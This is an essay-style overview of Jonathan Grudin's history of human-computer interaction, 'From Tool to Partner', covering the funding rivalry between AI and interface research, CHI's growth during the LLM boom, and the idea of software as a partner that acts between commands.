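# Jonathan Grudin's "From Tool to Partner": AI in the history of human-computer interaction

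## What the book is and how it tells the history

*From Tool to Partner* (2017), by Jonathan Grudin, is a history of human-computer interaction (HCI), the study and design of how people use computers. Grudin argues that several academic fields took up this subject separately, each with a different kind of computer user in mind, which is a large part of why they never merged. He also argues that software is turning from a tool that waits for commands into a partner that sometimes takes the initiative. Artificial intelligence matters to both arguments because AI researchers spent decades competing with interface researchers for money, and because software needs some intelligence to act well without instructions.

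Morgan & Claypool published the book in January 2017 as number 35 in a series of academic books on human-centered computing. Springer now sells it. According to the publisher's description, readers from any of the fields it covers can learn where to look for relevant work in the others, and where they won't find any.

### The author

As a student in 1970, Grudin read a *Life* magazine article forecasting computers with superhuman intelligence within several years, and he believed it. He reasoned that machines would soon do all the useful work and people should do what they enjoy, so he switched from physics to mathematics and from politics to literature. Grudin (2012) tells the story in an appendix of personal notes in *A Moving Target*, an earlier version of the history.

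The machines didn't arrive, and Grudin needed a job, so in the mid-1970s he worked as a programmer for Wang Laboratories, then a small electronics company near Boston. For two years he never saw the computer that ran his programs. He wrote code on paper, a secretary sent it off to be punched onto cards, and a van carried the cards 20 miles to a computer center. A printout came back that day or the next, perhaps reporting an error in line 20.

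He then earned a doctorate in cognitive psychology at the University of California, San Diego, and spent two summers during that time at MIT's AI Laboratory. After a research post in Cambridge, England, and a second period at Wang, he led a team from 1986 to 1989 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium of about 20 American companies with a strong interest in AI. He taught at the University of California, Irvine, for most of the 1990s, joined Microsoft in 1998, and retired in December 2022. He therefore writes about AI as someone from a neighboring field who once took its promises seriously enough to change his degree.

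### Four fields and the question of choice

Grudin traces three of his four fields to the three kinds of staff that early computers needed. Operators set switches, plugged in cables and replaced failed vacuum tubes. Managers decided what to compute and passed on the results. Programmers broke each problem into steps the machine could carry out.

Human factors, or ergonomics, is older than the computer. Its founders timed factory workers, and during the Second World War psychologists found that simple flaws in aircraft controls were causing deaths. Researchers in this tradition later turned to the computer operator's console. Information systems is a management discipline, and for its researchers a "user" was often a manager who read printed reports and never touched the computer. Programmers belonged to computer science, which became the home of CHI (computer-human interaction), a branch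 of HCI that psychologists and computer scientists built together. The first conference under the CHI name, in 1983, drew more than 1,000 people.

Unlike the other three fields, information science grew out of the work of librarians and of specialists who organized scientific literature on index cards and microfilm, long before computers had enough memory to store much text.

In Grudin's view, these fields differ largely in whether the user has a choice about using a computer. An airline's reservation clerk has to use the airline's computer system, while a traveler can book a flight without using a computer. Grudin calls optional use discretionary, and he treats the gradual shift toward it as central to HCI's history.

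An employer can train its staff, and someone who takes telephone orders repeats the same operation all day, so it is worth running a formal experiment to make that operation a few seconds faster. The traveler gets no training and can walk away, so first impressions matter more than the speed a person might reach after a year of practice, and a designer may learn enough by watching a few people try the system. People in laboratory experiments follow instructions in return for a reward, as employees do, so they represent employees reasonably well but customers poorly.

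In 1984 Grudin and Allan MacLean published a study in which people sometimes chose a slower interface, for aesthetic or other reasons, even though they knew a faster one well. A senior colleague who was building models of how to make expert users more efficient had asked them not to publish it, because evidence that people might not want more efficiency was a distraction from the larger effort.

The split also shows in the vocabulary. Information systems researchers have a much-cited theory of why office workers accept new software, called the Technology Acceptance Model. Grudin twice failed to find it online because he searched for "Technology Adoption Model". As a CHI researcher, he was used to thinking of people as adopting technology rather than accepting it as employees do.

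The fields' separation seems beyond dispute, but it is less clear how far choice explains it. After CHI's organizers set up their own professional group, the Human Factors Society checked how many of its computer specialists had joined and found surprisingly few. In 1994, when the CHI conference was more than a decade old, a *Harvard Business Review* article on usability concluded that user-centered design was in its infancy and didn't mention CHI. These facts don't show why the fields stayed apart, and Grudin himself names causes other than choice. For instance, American computer scientists publish their finished work at conferences, while researchers in the other fields save theirs for journals. CHI researchers are dismayed by the work in progress at the other fields' conferences and don't look for the stronger work in the journals. Researchers used to journals are frustrated by how selective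 the CHI conference is.

Whether people can choose to use a technology also changes over time. Word processors were once optional for people who could have kept their typewriters, but using one later became a condition of employment. Grudin says that discretion is only one factor. It explains very well why human factors and CHI separated, which was the puzzle that led him to the idea. It explains less about information science, whose history, in his account, has more to do with library schools and the falling price of storage.

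### Thirteen chapters and their ancestors

The book has 13 chapters. A preamble on why history is worth the trouble comes first, then a chapter on the decades before digital computers. Most of the rest go by period:

- 1945–1955, the vacuum tube years
- 1955–1965, when transistors made new visions of computing plausible
- 1965–1980, before personal computing
- 1980–1985, when discretionary use came into focus
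- 1985–1995, the success of graphical interfaces
- 1995–2005, the arrival of the Internet
- 2005–2015, under the title "Scaling"

The chronological chapters pause before 1980 for a chapter on hardware generations and end at 2015. The next chapter, "Reflection: Cultures and Bridges", covers why attempts to join the fields failed. It is followed by "A New Era" and a conclusion about HCI becoming ubiquitous. In *CHI 2019 Course*, Grudin used the same chapters to outline an 80-minute class at that year's CHI conference.

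Grudin had published most of this before 2017. *The Computer Reaches Out* (Grudin, 1990) described the computer's interface as moving outward over the decades, from hardware to software, then to people's thinking and finally to their social life. Grudin's annotated list of publications dates the idea about discretion to a 2004 encyclopedia article, and a longer journal article followed in 2005. He added information science to the account in 2011, in *Information Science and Human-Computer Interaction*, which uses the headings of the book's first four chapters almost word for word. Grudin says he made the book by rewriting and extending *A Moving Target*, a 2012 handbook chapter.

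*AI and HCI*, Grudin's 2009 article on AI in this series, written for *AI Magazine*, explains why the two fields stayed apart despite having so much in common. The 2012 chapter gives a fuller chronology of AI's booms and disappointments. The partner idea came later, in *Human-Computer Integration*, a 2016 essay Grudin wrote with Umer Farooq, a design researcher at Microsoft. They announced that the era of interaction was giving way to one in which people and software both act with some autonomy.

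The book discusses partnership in two passages, on pages 100 and 116, which Chauncey Wilson (2017) reprinted in *Want to Understand the Future of HCI?*, a review for the magazine of the User Experience Professionals Association. Much of page 116, about the generations that grew up without computers and with them, repeats the end of the 2012 chapter with small changes. But in 2017 Grudin added some lines on J. C. R. Licklider, the psychologist who imagined close cooperation between people and computers in 1960, and on a shift "from digital tools to digital partners". The 2012 conclusion mentions neither, so Grudin seems to have developed the title's idea of a partner mostly between 2012 and 2017.

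The details about discretionary use and about AI's funding and early forecasts come from Grudin's related papers, mainly those of 2009 and 2012, and the book may present them differently. The account of the partner idea draws on the 2016 essay and on pages 100 and 116 of the book.

### History as a perspective

Grudin doesn't claim to be neutral. In 2012 he wrote that a historical account is a perspective, which can get details wrong but is "never right in any final sense". He points out that few of the people who have written about HCI's past are trained historians and that many lived through it, which gives them "rich insights and questionable objectivity". He includes himself in this warning. His account draws on hundreds of interviews and conversations, and it follows technologies as they came into wide use, with little interest in who invented them first. This approach suits AI especially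 well, because an impressive demonstration can come decades before anyone uses the technology.

Wilson reports that the book's first chapter contains the same warning, including an admission that information science would get a lot of space and usability engineering rather little. His review is warm. After 40 years of practice that he considered interdisciplinary, he learned from the book that he had almost entirely missed information science and office automation, even though he had worked on office automation in the 1980s. This is one reader's experience, but it fits Grudin's description of how fields overlook each other's work.

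Wilson also complains that the book needed another round of editing to remove repetition, and that it gives only a few pages to the association of usability professionals. Wilson is a usability practitioner writing in that association's magazine, so the second complaint partly reflects professional loyalty. It still has merit, because if the great change in computing was that customers could refuse a product, then the people whose job was to find out why they refused it belong near the center of the story. Grudin admits a bias in chapter 1, but that doesn't make up for the missing coverage.

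A different objection to the division into periods is that a single set of periods for four fields will be wrong for some of them most of the time. Robert Soden and David Ribes presented a paper on historical method "beyond periodization" at HCIC's *The Future and History of HCI*, a June 2024 meeting of HCI researchers in Wisconsin. Grudin's own material shows why someone might want such a method. Graphical interfaces transformed CHI in the mid-1980s, but they had little effect on the government agencies and large organizations that the other fields studied until Windows 3.0 succeeded in 1990. The Web disrupted information systems and information science, while CHI researchers adapted to it easily. The boundaries also differ between the 2012 chapter, which has a single Internet era from 1995 to 2010, and the book, which divides the years after 1995 at 2005.

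This arrangement makes the history of AI especially hard to follow, because readers have to piece it together from separate sections. In the 2012 chapter, the section on 1980 to 1985 covers the start of the 1980s AI boom, but the collapse comes in the section on the next period, in the middle of a discussion of software for group work.

Still, Grudin has a decent reason to base his periods on hardware such as vacuum tubes and transistors. He thinks falling hardware prices drove nearly everything else, because they determined who could afford a computer and therefore who the users were. But this approach makes it easy to overlook questions with no obvious link to hardware, which more recent historians have taken up. Petrick, in *A Historiography of Human-Computer Interaction*, finds that scholars don't even agree on what HCI or a computer interface is, and looks to history and media studies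 for other approaches. Bødker, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *(Re)Connecting History to the Theory and Praxis of HCI*, introduced an issue of *ACM Transactions on Computer-Human Interaction* about whose technological labor matters. Grudin had edited that journal from 1997 to 2003. By his account, HCI's journals didn't consider history part of their scope in 2005, when he brought his scattered work on the subject together in an article.

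Schirvar (2023), in *Machinery for managers*, studies a single case, the first decade of research on the psychology of users at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, from 1973 to 1983, with secretaries and psychologists as the main characters. Grudin's seventy-year survey treats the same laboratory as a home of discretionary computing, but a secretary at an office word processor is in much the same position as the airline clerk. Grudin partly concedes this when he notes that the laboratory's best-known models described experts doing repetitive work and were most useful for people like telephone operators. So mandatory use was present at the founding of CHI, in the research that gave the field its first theory, and the line between the fields was less clear at the start than his scheme suggests.

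## Why AI and interface research competed

Funding for AI research has risen and fallen repeatedly. During an AI summer, governments and companies expect a great deal from the field and fund it generously. When the promised machines fail to arrive, sponsors cut their funding and an AI winter begins. In his 2009 article *AI and HCI*, Grudin argues that HCI languished during AI summers and grew during AI winters.

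### Different aims, overlapping budgets

According to Grudin, AI researchers set out to build a rival to human intelligence, while CHI researchers wanted to improve applications that were about to reach a large public. Building such a rival might take decades, and AI's main sponsors were governments, which could wait a long time, though not forever. CHI took its direction from companies that had mass-market products and wanted results soon.

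The fields also needed different computers, so for decades they had little reason to work on the same machines. AI programs ran on mainframes and later on expensive workstations, while CHI researchers cared about machines that ordinary people could buy. In his 2012 history, Grudin adds that progress in hardware let AI laboratories buy the same large amount of computing for less money, while interface designers got more computing at the same low price.

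These differences help explain why the fields stayed apart, but not why one should shrink when the other grows. That would require them to draw on the same money and students, which Grudin's own premises make doubtful. In a 2006 column quoted in Nova's *About AI and HCI*, Grudin wrote that AI relied heavily on government funding and CHI primarily on industry. If so, a cut in Pentagon funding for AI would not increase a software company's research budget.

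Grudin's best evidence comes from organizations that funded both AI and interface research. The MCC consortium turned down some HCI projects because they didn't promise to raise productivity tenfold. In the early 1990s the National Science Foundation (NSF) moved much of its Human Interaction Program's budget to AI topics. One program manager told Grudin he was proudest of doubling the money for natural language understanding. A group of AI researchers also quietly persuaded an NSF manager to give them a large part of the budget for collaboration systems, which dismayed an associate director.

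The budgets did overlap, but the NSF episodes happened during an AI winter. AI researchers who had lost their Pentagon funding sought replacement money from HCI's budgets, so the winter hurt HCI too.

### What forecasts of superintelligence did to interface research

Anyone who expects machines to become smarter than people within fifteen years has little reason to work on screen layouts and command names. Grudin points out that such machines would solve any remaining interface problems themselves, "assuming that interacting with humans was a priority for intelligent machines".

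Such forecasts were common. In 1960 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an "ultraintelligent machine" in the twentieth century. The boldest forecast came from Marvin Minsky of MIT, whom *Life* magazine quoted as expecting a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years, after which it would educate itself to genius level in a few months.

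Wilson's review of the book for UXPA dates the *Life* article to 1968, but Grudin's reference list gives the issue of November 20, 1970, which fits his memory of reading it as a student that year. Minsky's forecast comes from a journalist's report of what he said, so it is weaker evidence than the forecasts Simon and Good published themselves. Still, other AI researchers told the same journalist that Minsky's timetable was ambitious and that they needed 15 years, which would have meant a machine by 1985.

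Grudin attributes this confidence partly to training. Most of AI's founders were mathematicians or logicians who worked on theorems and board games, where a few exact rules cover everything. If intelligence consists of applying such rules, a computer seems very close to having it. John McCarthy, who coined the term artificial intelligence, later wrote that the goal had been to get away from studying human behavior. HCI researchers, by contrast, think no set of formal rules is enough to design a complicated interface, so designers have to test it on people. This difference might have made it hard for the two fields to work together even with unlimited money.

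In the 1980s, AI researchers and journalists predicted that people would soon speak to computers in ordinary language, which made research on menus and mice look like a waste of effort. In 1985 the research firm Ovum predicted that revenue from speech and language products would grow tenfold by 1990, but by 1991 it had grown by less than a fifth.

In 1970 Nicholas Negroponte of MIT argued that a computer is dangerous if it acts without understanding the context, and concluded that machines had to learn to understand speech. Grudin also finds a gap in this reasoning, since a computer can remain a tool used by people who understand the context. J. C. R. Licklider, who directed Pentagon money to AI laboratories in the early 1960s, had already written that the time before intelligent machines arrived would be worth using well, whether that took 10 years or 500.

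Grudin gives no example of a sponsor who refused to pay for interface research because they expected superintelligence. His closest example is MCC's demand for a tenfold gain.

### Summers and winters from 1960 to the 1990s

The clearest example is the lull in AI in 1960. The first reasoning and translation programs had disappointed people, and the managers of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory were looking for new uses for two huge government-funded computers, the TX-0 and TX-2. They gave time on the machines to a new graduate student, Ivan Sutherland, who built Sketchpad, a drawing program with the first graphical user interface. According to Grudin, interface research got these computers because enthusiasm for AI had faded.

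After the Soviet launch of Sputnik, American spending on science grew, and much of it reached AI through ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency (later called DARPA). Project MAC at MIT, which Minsky helped found, started with $14 million in 1963 and was receiving more than $20 million a year by the late 1960s. HCI researchers struggled to attract funds and students.

The first long AI winter followed. ARPA had started a large speech-understanding program in 1971 and ended it in 1975. In Britain, James Lighthill's 1973 report for a government research council was so negative about AI's prospects on real-world problems that public funding nearly disappeared. Grudin pairs these cuts with the formation of influential HCI laboratories at Xerox PARC, IBM, Digital, Bell Labs, the University of California, San Diego, and a psychology unit of Britain's Medical Research Council. The timing fits, but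 four of the six were company laboratories, which gained no money from ARPA's cuts. Xerox had opened PARC in 1970, before the winter, and in 1971 Allen Newell, another of AI's founders, proposed a project there on the psychology of computing.

In 1981 Japan launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build intelligent computers, which alarmed Western governments into spending again. Congress relaxed antitrust law so that American companies could found MCC together in 1982. DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, and the initiative's annual budget reached $400 million in 1988. European and British programs spent over $200 million a year on AI from 1984. About 150 American companies invested an estimated $2 billion in 1985. Ted Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, a comparison of that boom with the present one, gives about $1 billion for the same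 year. The two figures agree if Senator's is in 1985 dollars and the other is in 2009 dollars, since prices roughly doubled between those years.

The Strategic Computing researchers promised a self-driving land vehicle, an automated assistant for pilots and a system for managing a battlefield. By the end of the decade DARPA had spent $2 billion without getting any of them, so it cut the funding. Attendance at the conference of AAAI, the main American AI society, fell from 4,000–5,000 in 1986–1988 to under 3,000 in 1990 and under 2,000 in 1991. The companies that made special computers for Lisp, the programming language of most AI research, collapsed. Meanwhile, many computer science departments made HCI part of their core curriculum and hired people to teach it, and the number of graduate students rose in HCI and fell in AI.

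### Other explanations for the pattern

Three downturns are not many to base a theory on, and the line between downturn and boom is unclear. Grudin calls the 1960 lull a cold front rather than a full winter. Senator's history includes the 1966 ALPAC report, in which an American scientific committee judged machine translation a failure. That report came out during the period Grudin counts as the first AI summer.

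A bigger problem is that cheap computers can explain both HCI's rise and AI's fall. They let more people use computers, which gave interface researchers more to study and companies more reason to pay them. They also ruined the makers of Lisp machines, because by the late 1980s Lisp ran about as well on cheaper computers such as the Macintosh. Senator also blames general-purpose workstations, whose makers had far more customers. If so, the two fields could have moved in opposite directions without taking funding from each other.

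The dates also don't fit well with the idea that interface research gained ground during AI winters. CHI's professional group formed in 1982 and held its first conference in 1983, as the AI boom was starting. The Macintosh succeeded in 1985 and 1986, in the middle of the boom, and drew computer scientists into CHI. Its sales were poor at first and recovered because of a fourfold increase in memory, a laser printer and desktop publishing software, not because of an AI winter.

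Grudin can reply that HCI would have grown faster without the competition, and paper counts give this some support. Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) collected every paper in CHI's proceedings from 1982 to 2026 for *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* CHI published 58 papers in 1983 and, despite the Macintosh's release in 1984, didn't reach that number again until 1992, after the AI winter had set in. It averaged 43 papers a year from 1985 to 1989 and 66 in the 1990s.

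This is a rough measure, since a committee decides how many papers to accept. The later figures are also harder to reconcile with the theory, because CHI grew from 93 papers in 2005 to 484 in 2015 while AI was recovering. Part of that growth came from an added track for short papers.

Henry Lieberman (2009), in *User Interface Goals, AI Opportunities*, explains the divide as a disagreement about how to make computers easy to use, without appealing to money. His article appeared in the same issue of *AI Magazine* as Grudin's. One camp wanted intelligent software, and the other wanted direct manipulation, in which people act on visible objects such as icons. HCI researchers thought AI was unreliable, and AI researchers thought interfaces were cosmetic. Lieberman adds that the usual tests put AI at a disadvantage, because a short laboratory comparison can end before software that learns from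 a user has had time to become helpful.

Lieberman's account applies in good years as well as bad, so it can explain distance between the fields that budgets alone can't. But it doesn't explain why HCI did better in some decades than in others, because prejudice doesn't rise and fall with DARPA's spending. On the evidence so far, AI and HCI did compete for money inside MCC and the NSF, but this competition probably contributed much less to HCI's growth than the falling price of computers.

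### The present boom

By 2009, computing had become cheap enough for machine learning to run on ordinary PCs and, through a browser, on distant servers. In his article that year, Grudin wrote that this "all but guarantees" that AI would keep moving into the CHI mainstream. He added that the fields would work well together only if researchers kept exaggerated claims out of their work. He also worried about where the two groups would meet, since attendance at their conferences had peaked years earlier.

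In *CHI 2010*, a report from the following year's conference, Bernstein described a growing synthesis of intelligent software and interface design after a long period of mudslinging.

The boom in large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, is a much harder test of the old pattern, in which HCI suffered when AI boomed. Senator cites corporate AI investment of more than $252 billion in 2024. At the AAAI conference, papers with LLMs in the title rose from 2 in 2023 to 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. Yet submissions to CHI more than doubled in three years, according to Mayer, Freeman and Zaga's *Insights Into the Papers Track First Round Outcomes* (2025). The numbers of published papers come from Kosch and colleagues.

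| CHI conference | Submissions | Published papers | Published as share of submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3,182 | 879 | 28% |
| 2024 | 4,046 | 1,057 | 26% |
| 2025 | 5,014 | 1,249 | 25% |
| 2026 | 6,730 | 1,703 | 25% |

These counts probably overstate the field's growth. Language models make papers quicker to write, and Schöning (2026), in *What Happens When CHI Reaches 30,000 Submissions in 2030?*, urges the community to prepare for a "tsunami of AI-accelerated papers". The number of published papers isn't independent evidence of growth, because CHI accepts a fairly steady share of submissions, about a quarter. Even so, the figures don't suggest that AI has left HCI short of researchers. In 2026, submissions increased markedly in all but two of CHI's 18 subject areas.

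It is harder to say how much of this work concerns AI. *The LLM-ification of CHI* (2025), a literature review, found 153 papers about LLMs among the 4,077 that CHI published from 2020 to 2024, just under 4%. But the deadlines for four of those five conferences passed before ChatGPT came out, and the count leaves out other kinds of AI. Kosch and colleagues write that CHI's subject matter has shifted "decisively" toward AI, though they give no percentage for 2025 or 2026. They also found that hyphenated words became 53% more frequent between 2020 and 2026, which they connect with terms like "human-AI" and "LLM-based". Eight of the ten CHI 2026 workshops numbered 36 to 45 have AI or LLMs in their titles, but this is weak evidence because the list is alphabetical and this range includes the titles that begin with "Human-AI".

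HCI has moved toward AI much as Grudin predicted, and largely for the reason he gave. Anyone with a browser can now use a model running in a data center, and CHI researchers have always studied technologies as they come into wide use. His worry about exaggerated claims looks less important, because the fields came together while researchers and the popular press were again debating whether machines would overtake people. This also counts against the idea that expecting superintelligence makes interface research seem pointless. Once millions of people were using AI, researchers had plenty of interface problems to study, whatever they expected to happen later.

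However, the CHI figures show only one side of the convergence. Grudin also expected AI researchers to learn HCI skills, and a count of CHI papers can't show whether they have. Not everyone in HCI welcomes the change. *Human-Centred AI or AI-Enabled HCI?* (Rogers, Churchill and colleagues, 2026), which introduced a panel at that year's CHI, described a field in crisis over how, what and when to use AI.

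Another AI winter would test the theory again. Senator describes three ways a boom can end. It can end in disillusionment, as it did in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that applied rules written down from human specialists. They failed on problems at the limits of what their rules covered, and they were expensive to maintain. A boom can also fade slowly, as people learn what the technology is good for and build it into larger systems. Or the technology can meet expectations and transform the world, as the Internet did. Senator hopes the boom will fade slowly and considers that the most likely outcome.

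Grudin has some reasons for caution, including an MIT project's finding that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. But he notes that today's specialized hardware comes from some of the richest corporations, while the makers of Lisp machines sold small numbers, mostly to research laboratories. He wrote soon after GPT-5's release in 2025, and models have become far more capable since then. This weakens the comparison with expert systems, although investors can still overpay for a technology that works.

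If another AI winter comes, HCI may not benefit as it did in the 1990s. HCI researchers worked on a largely separate subject then, but many now study language models or build software with them, so they could lose their sponsors when AI researchers do.

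## What makes software a partner and not a tool

The partner idea goes back to J. C. R. Licklider's 1960 essay *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, reprinted in Digital Systems Research Center's *In Memoriam* (1990). Licklider took the word symbiosis from biology. The fig tree can't reproduce unless a certain insect pollinates it, and that insect depends on the tree for food because its larvae live and feed inside the flowers.

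### Licklider's interim

Licklider wrote that with the machines of the past, the operator supplied all the initiative, and the equipment only extended an arm or an eye. In the large automated systems of his day, the remaining people mostly did the jobs engineers had failed to automate. He wanted a computer that would work alongside a person who was still working out what the problem was.

In 1957 J. C. R. Licklider recorded his own working hours and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think. Once he spent several hours on calculations to make six experiments comparable, then needed only a few seconds to see what they showed. Based on this evidence from one person, he proposed that people set the goals, form hypotheses, judge the results and handle rare situations that no program covered. Computers would turn hypotheses into models, test them against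 data, plot the graphs and sometimes suggest what to do.

An Air Force study group had estimated that machines wouldn't do much militarily useful thinking on their own before 1980, which was 20 years away. Licklider allowed five of those years to develop human-computer symbiosis and 15 to use it, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". To avoid an argument with AI enthusiasts, he conceded that machines would eventually do most of the thinking.

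In their 2016 essay, Farooq and Grudin read Licklider as forecasting three eras: human-computer interaction, then symbiosis, then machines that surpass people. They think the first era took 50 years instead of five, and that the second has begun. They point out that the displays and input devices Licklider asked for now exist and that speech recognition has improved greatly.

This shows that the equipment arrived, but it is weaker evidence of symbiosis. Licklider mainly wanted computers to help people formulate questions, and the software of 2016 did little of that. One of Farooq and Grudin's examples is an email program that puts important messages first, which saves time but isn't much help to a scientist who doesn't yet know what to ask.

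### Acting between commands

Farooq and Grudin define integration as a partnership in which people and software both "act with autonomy", so designers have to consider their behavior together. They contrast this with stimulus and response. For decades a computer read a deck of cards, returned a printout and waited for the next deck. Later it waited for a typed command or a click. Sometimes the program gave the instructions and a person typed in the data, but Farooq and Grudin don't count that as a partnership either.

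They consider the most dramatic change to be in what a computer does when nobody is interacting with it, which made the change invisible. For example, a browser may load a page in advance because the reader will probably open it next. In their main scenario, a woman named Arya sets her alarm for 7:00, but it wakes her at 6:44 because bad weather will slow her drive to an 8:30 meeting.

Software must do more than act without a command to be a partner. Farooq and Grudin describe a couple who hire a cook and specify the week's menu. The cook, who prepares the meals and leaves, is an assistant. In a second case, the husband cooks. His wife wants burgers, but he has noticed that the ingredients for a stir-fry are about to go bad. He asks her to chop the vegetables and say how spicy the sauce should be. He is a partner because the two negotiate and each can bring up something the other didn't know.

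They also distinguish partnership from mixed initiative, in which either side may take the next step. A diner who orders from a menu is giving a command. If the waiter mentions that the trout is especially good today, the exchange involves a little mixed initiative, but the diner still decides. The relationship becomes a partnership when the diner asks a chef they know to choose the meal.

The husband counts as a partner because he negotiates, and the chef because the chef is trusted to act without instructions. If acting without instructions is enough, then a thermostat is a partner too, since it turns on the heating while everyone is asleep. If partnership requires negotiation, then most of Farooq and Grudin's examples, including the browser and the email program, are not partners. Farooq and Grudin answer that interaction and integration lie on a continuum, and that software now takes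 the initiative "often enough" to count. It therefore seems best to treat partnership as a matter of degree. Software is more of a partner if it does more that matters without a new command, and if it and the person can do more to change each other's plans.

Licklider wanted the computer to work closely with a person, contributing while they think, whereas Farooq and Grudin emphasize what it does while the person is away. A chatbot that helps someone work out a research question, but acts only when it receives a message, would come close to Licklider's symbiosis and still be mostly a tool by Grudin's standard.

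### Integration with the body

The word "integration" soon acquired a wider meaning. Farooq and Grudin had written that cyborgs might come later, and *Next Steps in Human-Computer Integration* (Mueller, Lopes and colleagues, 2020) included them. Grudin was one of the paper's 26 authors, and it came out of a five-day workshop of people who build or study such systems.

They kept the term "symbiosis" for cases where people and technology share control, and added "fusion", in which a device extends the body or the body extends a device. One of their examples gives the wearer two extra robotic arms, controlled with the feet. Another stimulates the wrist muscles electrically so that the user's hand draws what a computer has calculated.

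The paper also sets limits. A pacemaker doesn't count, because it gives the patient no interface and no control. A government of AI agents that dictated human laws wouldn't count as symbiosis, because people would have lost their say. This second exclusion gives the partner idea an upper limit, since software that takes over every decision is no longer a partner.

Fusion is less useful for distinguishing partners from tools. The wearer controls the robotic arms almost entirely, so by the 2016 definition they are tools, however closely they fit the body. Integration had become an emerging research area of its own by 2022, when Semertzidis, Fang and colleagues looked back on it in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Human-Computer Integration*. But the term no longer refers specifically to software that acts on its own initiative, which may be one reason to prefer the book's plainer word,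 "partner".

### The TurboTax example

Farooq and Grudin apply their idea to TurboTax, software that Americans use to prepare their tax returns. The version for the 2015 tax year opened by asking users how they felt about doing their taxes. It then requested earlier returns and accounting data that it could import and asked some background questions, much as a human tax consultant would.

Next the program let the user choose between answering more questions and going straight to filling in the forms, a choice that a consultant wouldn't offer. Control could therefore shift back and forth, with the user making decisions at one moment and looking for documents at the program's request the next. After the user entered a 1099, a form that reports certain kinds of income, the program asked whether to add another or come back to it later. It could also check a child's date of birth against the social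 security number.

In the usual view, the user has to learn the software. Here the software learns about the user, and no manual is necessary.

TurboTax is a good example of mixed initiative but a weaker one of partnership, because nearly everything happens after the user opens the program. Farooq and Grudin suggest that it might next alert people when a refund should have arrived, or ask them to report an audit. That would be closer to what they mean by a partner, since the program would keep track of the user's taxes after the return was filed.

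The partner view changes what designers pay attention to. People may accept an abrupt error message from a machine but not from a colleague. A self-driving car could detect drooping eyelids and tell the driver how far it is to the next rest area. Designing for two parties is harder than designing for one, and Farooq and Grudin don't recommend it everywhere. They think getting the basic interaction right first can be enough for a very new technology.

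Evaluation changes more, because a laboratory test can measure how quickly someone completes a form but not whether they come to trust the program over several years. Usage data show what people did but rarely why. Researchers who study software for groups ran into this problem in the 1980s, because group dynamics develop over time. Farooq and Grudin expect the same problem with single-user programs, so they recommend watching people use software in everyday life over long periods. They had no inside knowledge of how Intuit develops TurboTax, and they report no such study of it. Their case for changing methods is plausible, but they don't show that the change produces better software.

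### Whose interests the software serves

Farooq and Grudin weren't sure why TurboTax asked about feelings. The question might have been meant to calm people down, or to find out who would pay for additional services. Calming users is good for everyone, but selling them services benefits Intuit and possibly not the user. Software has to satisfy its owner as well as its users, and their interests diverge. Grudin calls this one of two serious challenges on page 100 of the book, in a passage that UXPA reprinted.

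Grudin's example is a car's collision-avoidance system. One action has a 30% chance of injuring the driver, and another has a 70% chance of injuring a pedestrian. If each action endangers only the person named and the injuries would be equally bad, a system that minimizes total harm puts the driver at risk, because in a thousand such emergencies 300 drivers would be hurt instead of 700 pedestrians.

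The answer changes if the driver's injury would be more than about 2.3 times as bad as the pedestrian's, which could easily happen if the driver might die and the pedestrian might break an ankle. The number of people in the car also matters. If three people each face a 30% risk, the expected number of injuries is 0.9, and the pedestrian becomes the one to endanger. A family's car would then behave differently from a commuter's car on the same street.

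These sums treat everyone's injuries alike, which is a moral choice that probabilities can't justify. The driver may have paid for the car expecting it to protect them. The pedestrian never agreed to anything, but may have stepped into the road without looking. A carmaker that sells to drivers has a commercial reason to count a driver's injury as three times as important as a pedestrian's, which would reverse the result. Grudin thinks software that knows more about everyone involved might handle such trade-offs better, though it will always be "a balancing act". More knowledge would improve the estimates of 30% and 70%, but it wouldn't settle how much weight the driver's injury should get.

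"With autonomy comes responsibility," Grudin adds. But a self-driving car can't pay damages or go to prison, so the responsibility has to fall on some person or company. A human driver who swerves decides in a fraction of a second, but someone has to choose the software's rule months earlier, with plenty of time to think, which makes the choice harder to excuse.

Most conflicts are more ordinary than this. *Paradigm shift from Human Computer Interaction to Integration* (Farooq and Grudin, 2017), a proposal for a discussion session at CHI, mentions a website designed to keep visitors who would rather finish quickly and leave. Another conflict occurs in Arya's day, when she starts getting ads for weight loss after her 40th birthday and wonders whether her fitness watch is sharing her data with advertisers. The 2016 essay lists the selection of those ads as an example of integration. The software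 does act between commands, but it doesn't seem to be working for Arya.

### Competence that doesn't carry over

The other challenge on page 100 concerns what people expect of a partner. Someone who is knowledgeable and graceful in one situation is usually much the same in a related one, while software is often "totally incapable outside a narrow focus". People who have watched a program behave thoughtfully may therefore trust it where they shouldn't. Grudin wants designers to learn what people expect of partners, and everyone else to learn the limits of machines. (How far this still applies to much broader systems is a question for the record of intelligent agents.)

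This problem gets worse as software becomes more of a partner. Licklider left rare situations to people and warned that unlikely possibilities, taken together, are often too probable to ignore. But his arrangement works only if the person is paying attention. Arya has been skimming a newspaper when sunlight on the wet road hides the lane markings and her car returns control to her.

In 2009, Grudin answered Negroponte's demand for machines that understand their context by writing that computers aren't dangerous "as long as they remain tools controlled by people who understand the context". This is reasonable as a claim about accidents, but taken literally it is too strong, since a person who understands the context can still use a tool to hurt someone.

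Grudin doesn't connect this remark with the partner idea in the 2016 essay or on page 100, but the two are hard to reconcile. A partner sometimes acts when nobody is controlling it, and then his reason for not worrying no longer applies. Some partners are still fairly safe, since a browser that loads the wrong page in advance does almost no harm, but their safety has to come from something other than constant control. Designers can limit what software does alone to actions that are easy to undo, or require it to ask first. Otherwise the software must understand the context well enough to be left alone, in which case Negroponte was right about what partners need, even if he was wrong about tools.

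Farooq and Grudin raised a similar question in their 2017 session proposal when they asked whether a machine should try to understand a person in real time or simply embody what its designers understood. Designers can't foresee everything, so the second option works best where surprises are rare or do little harm.

### The case for keeping tools

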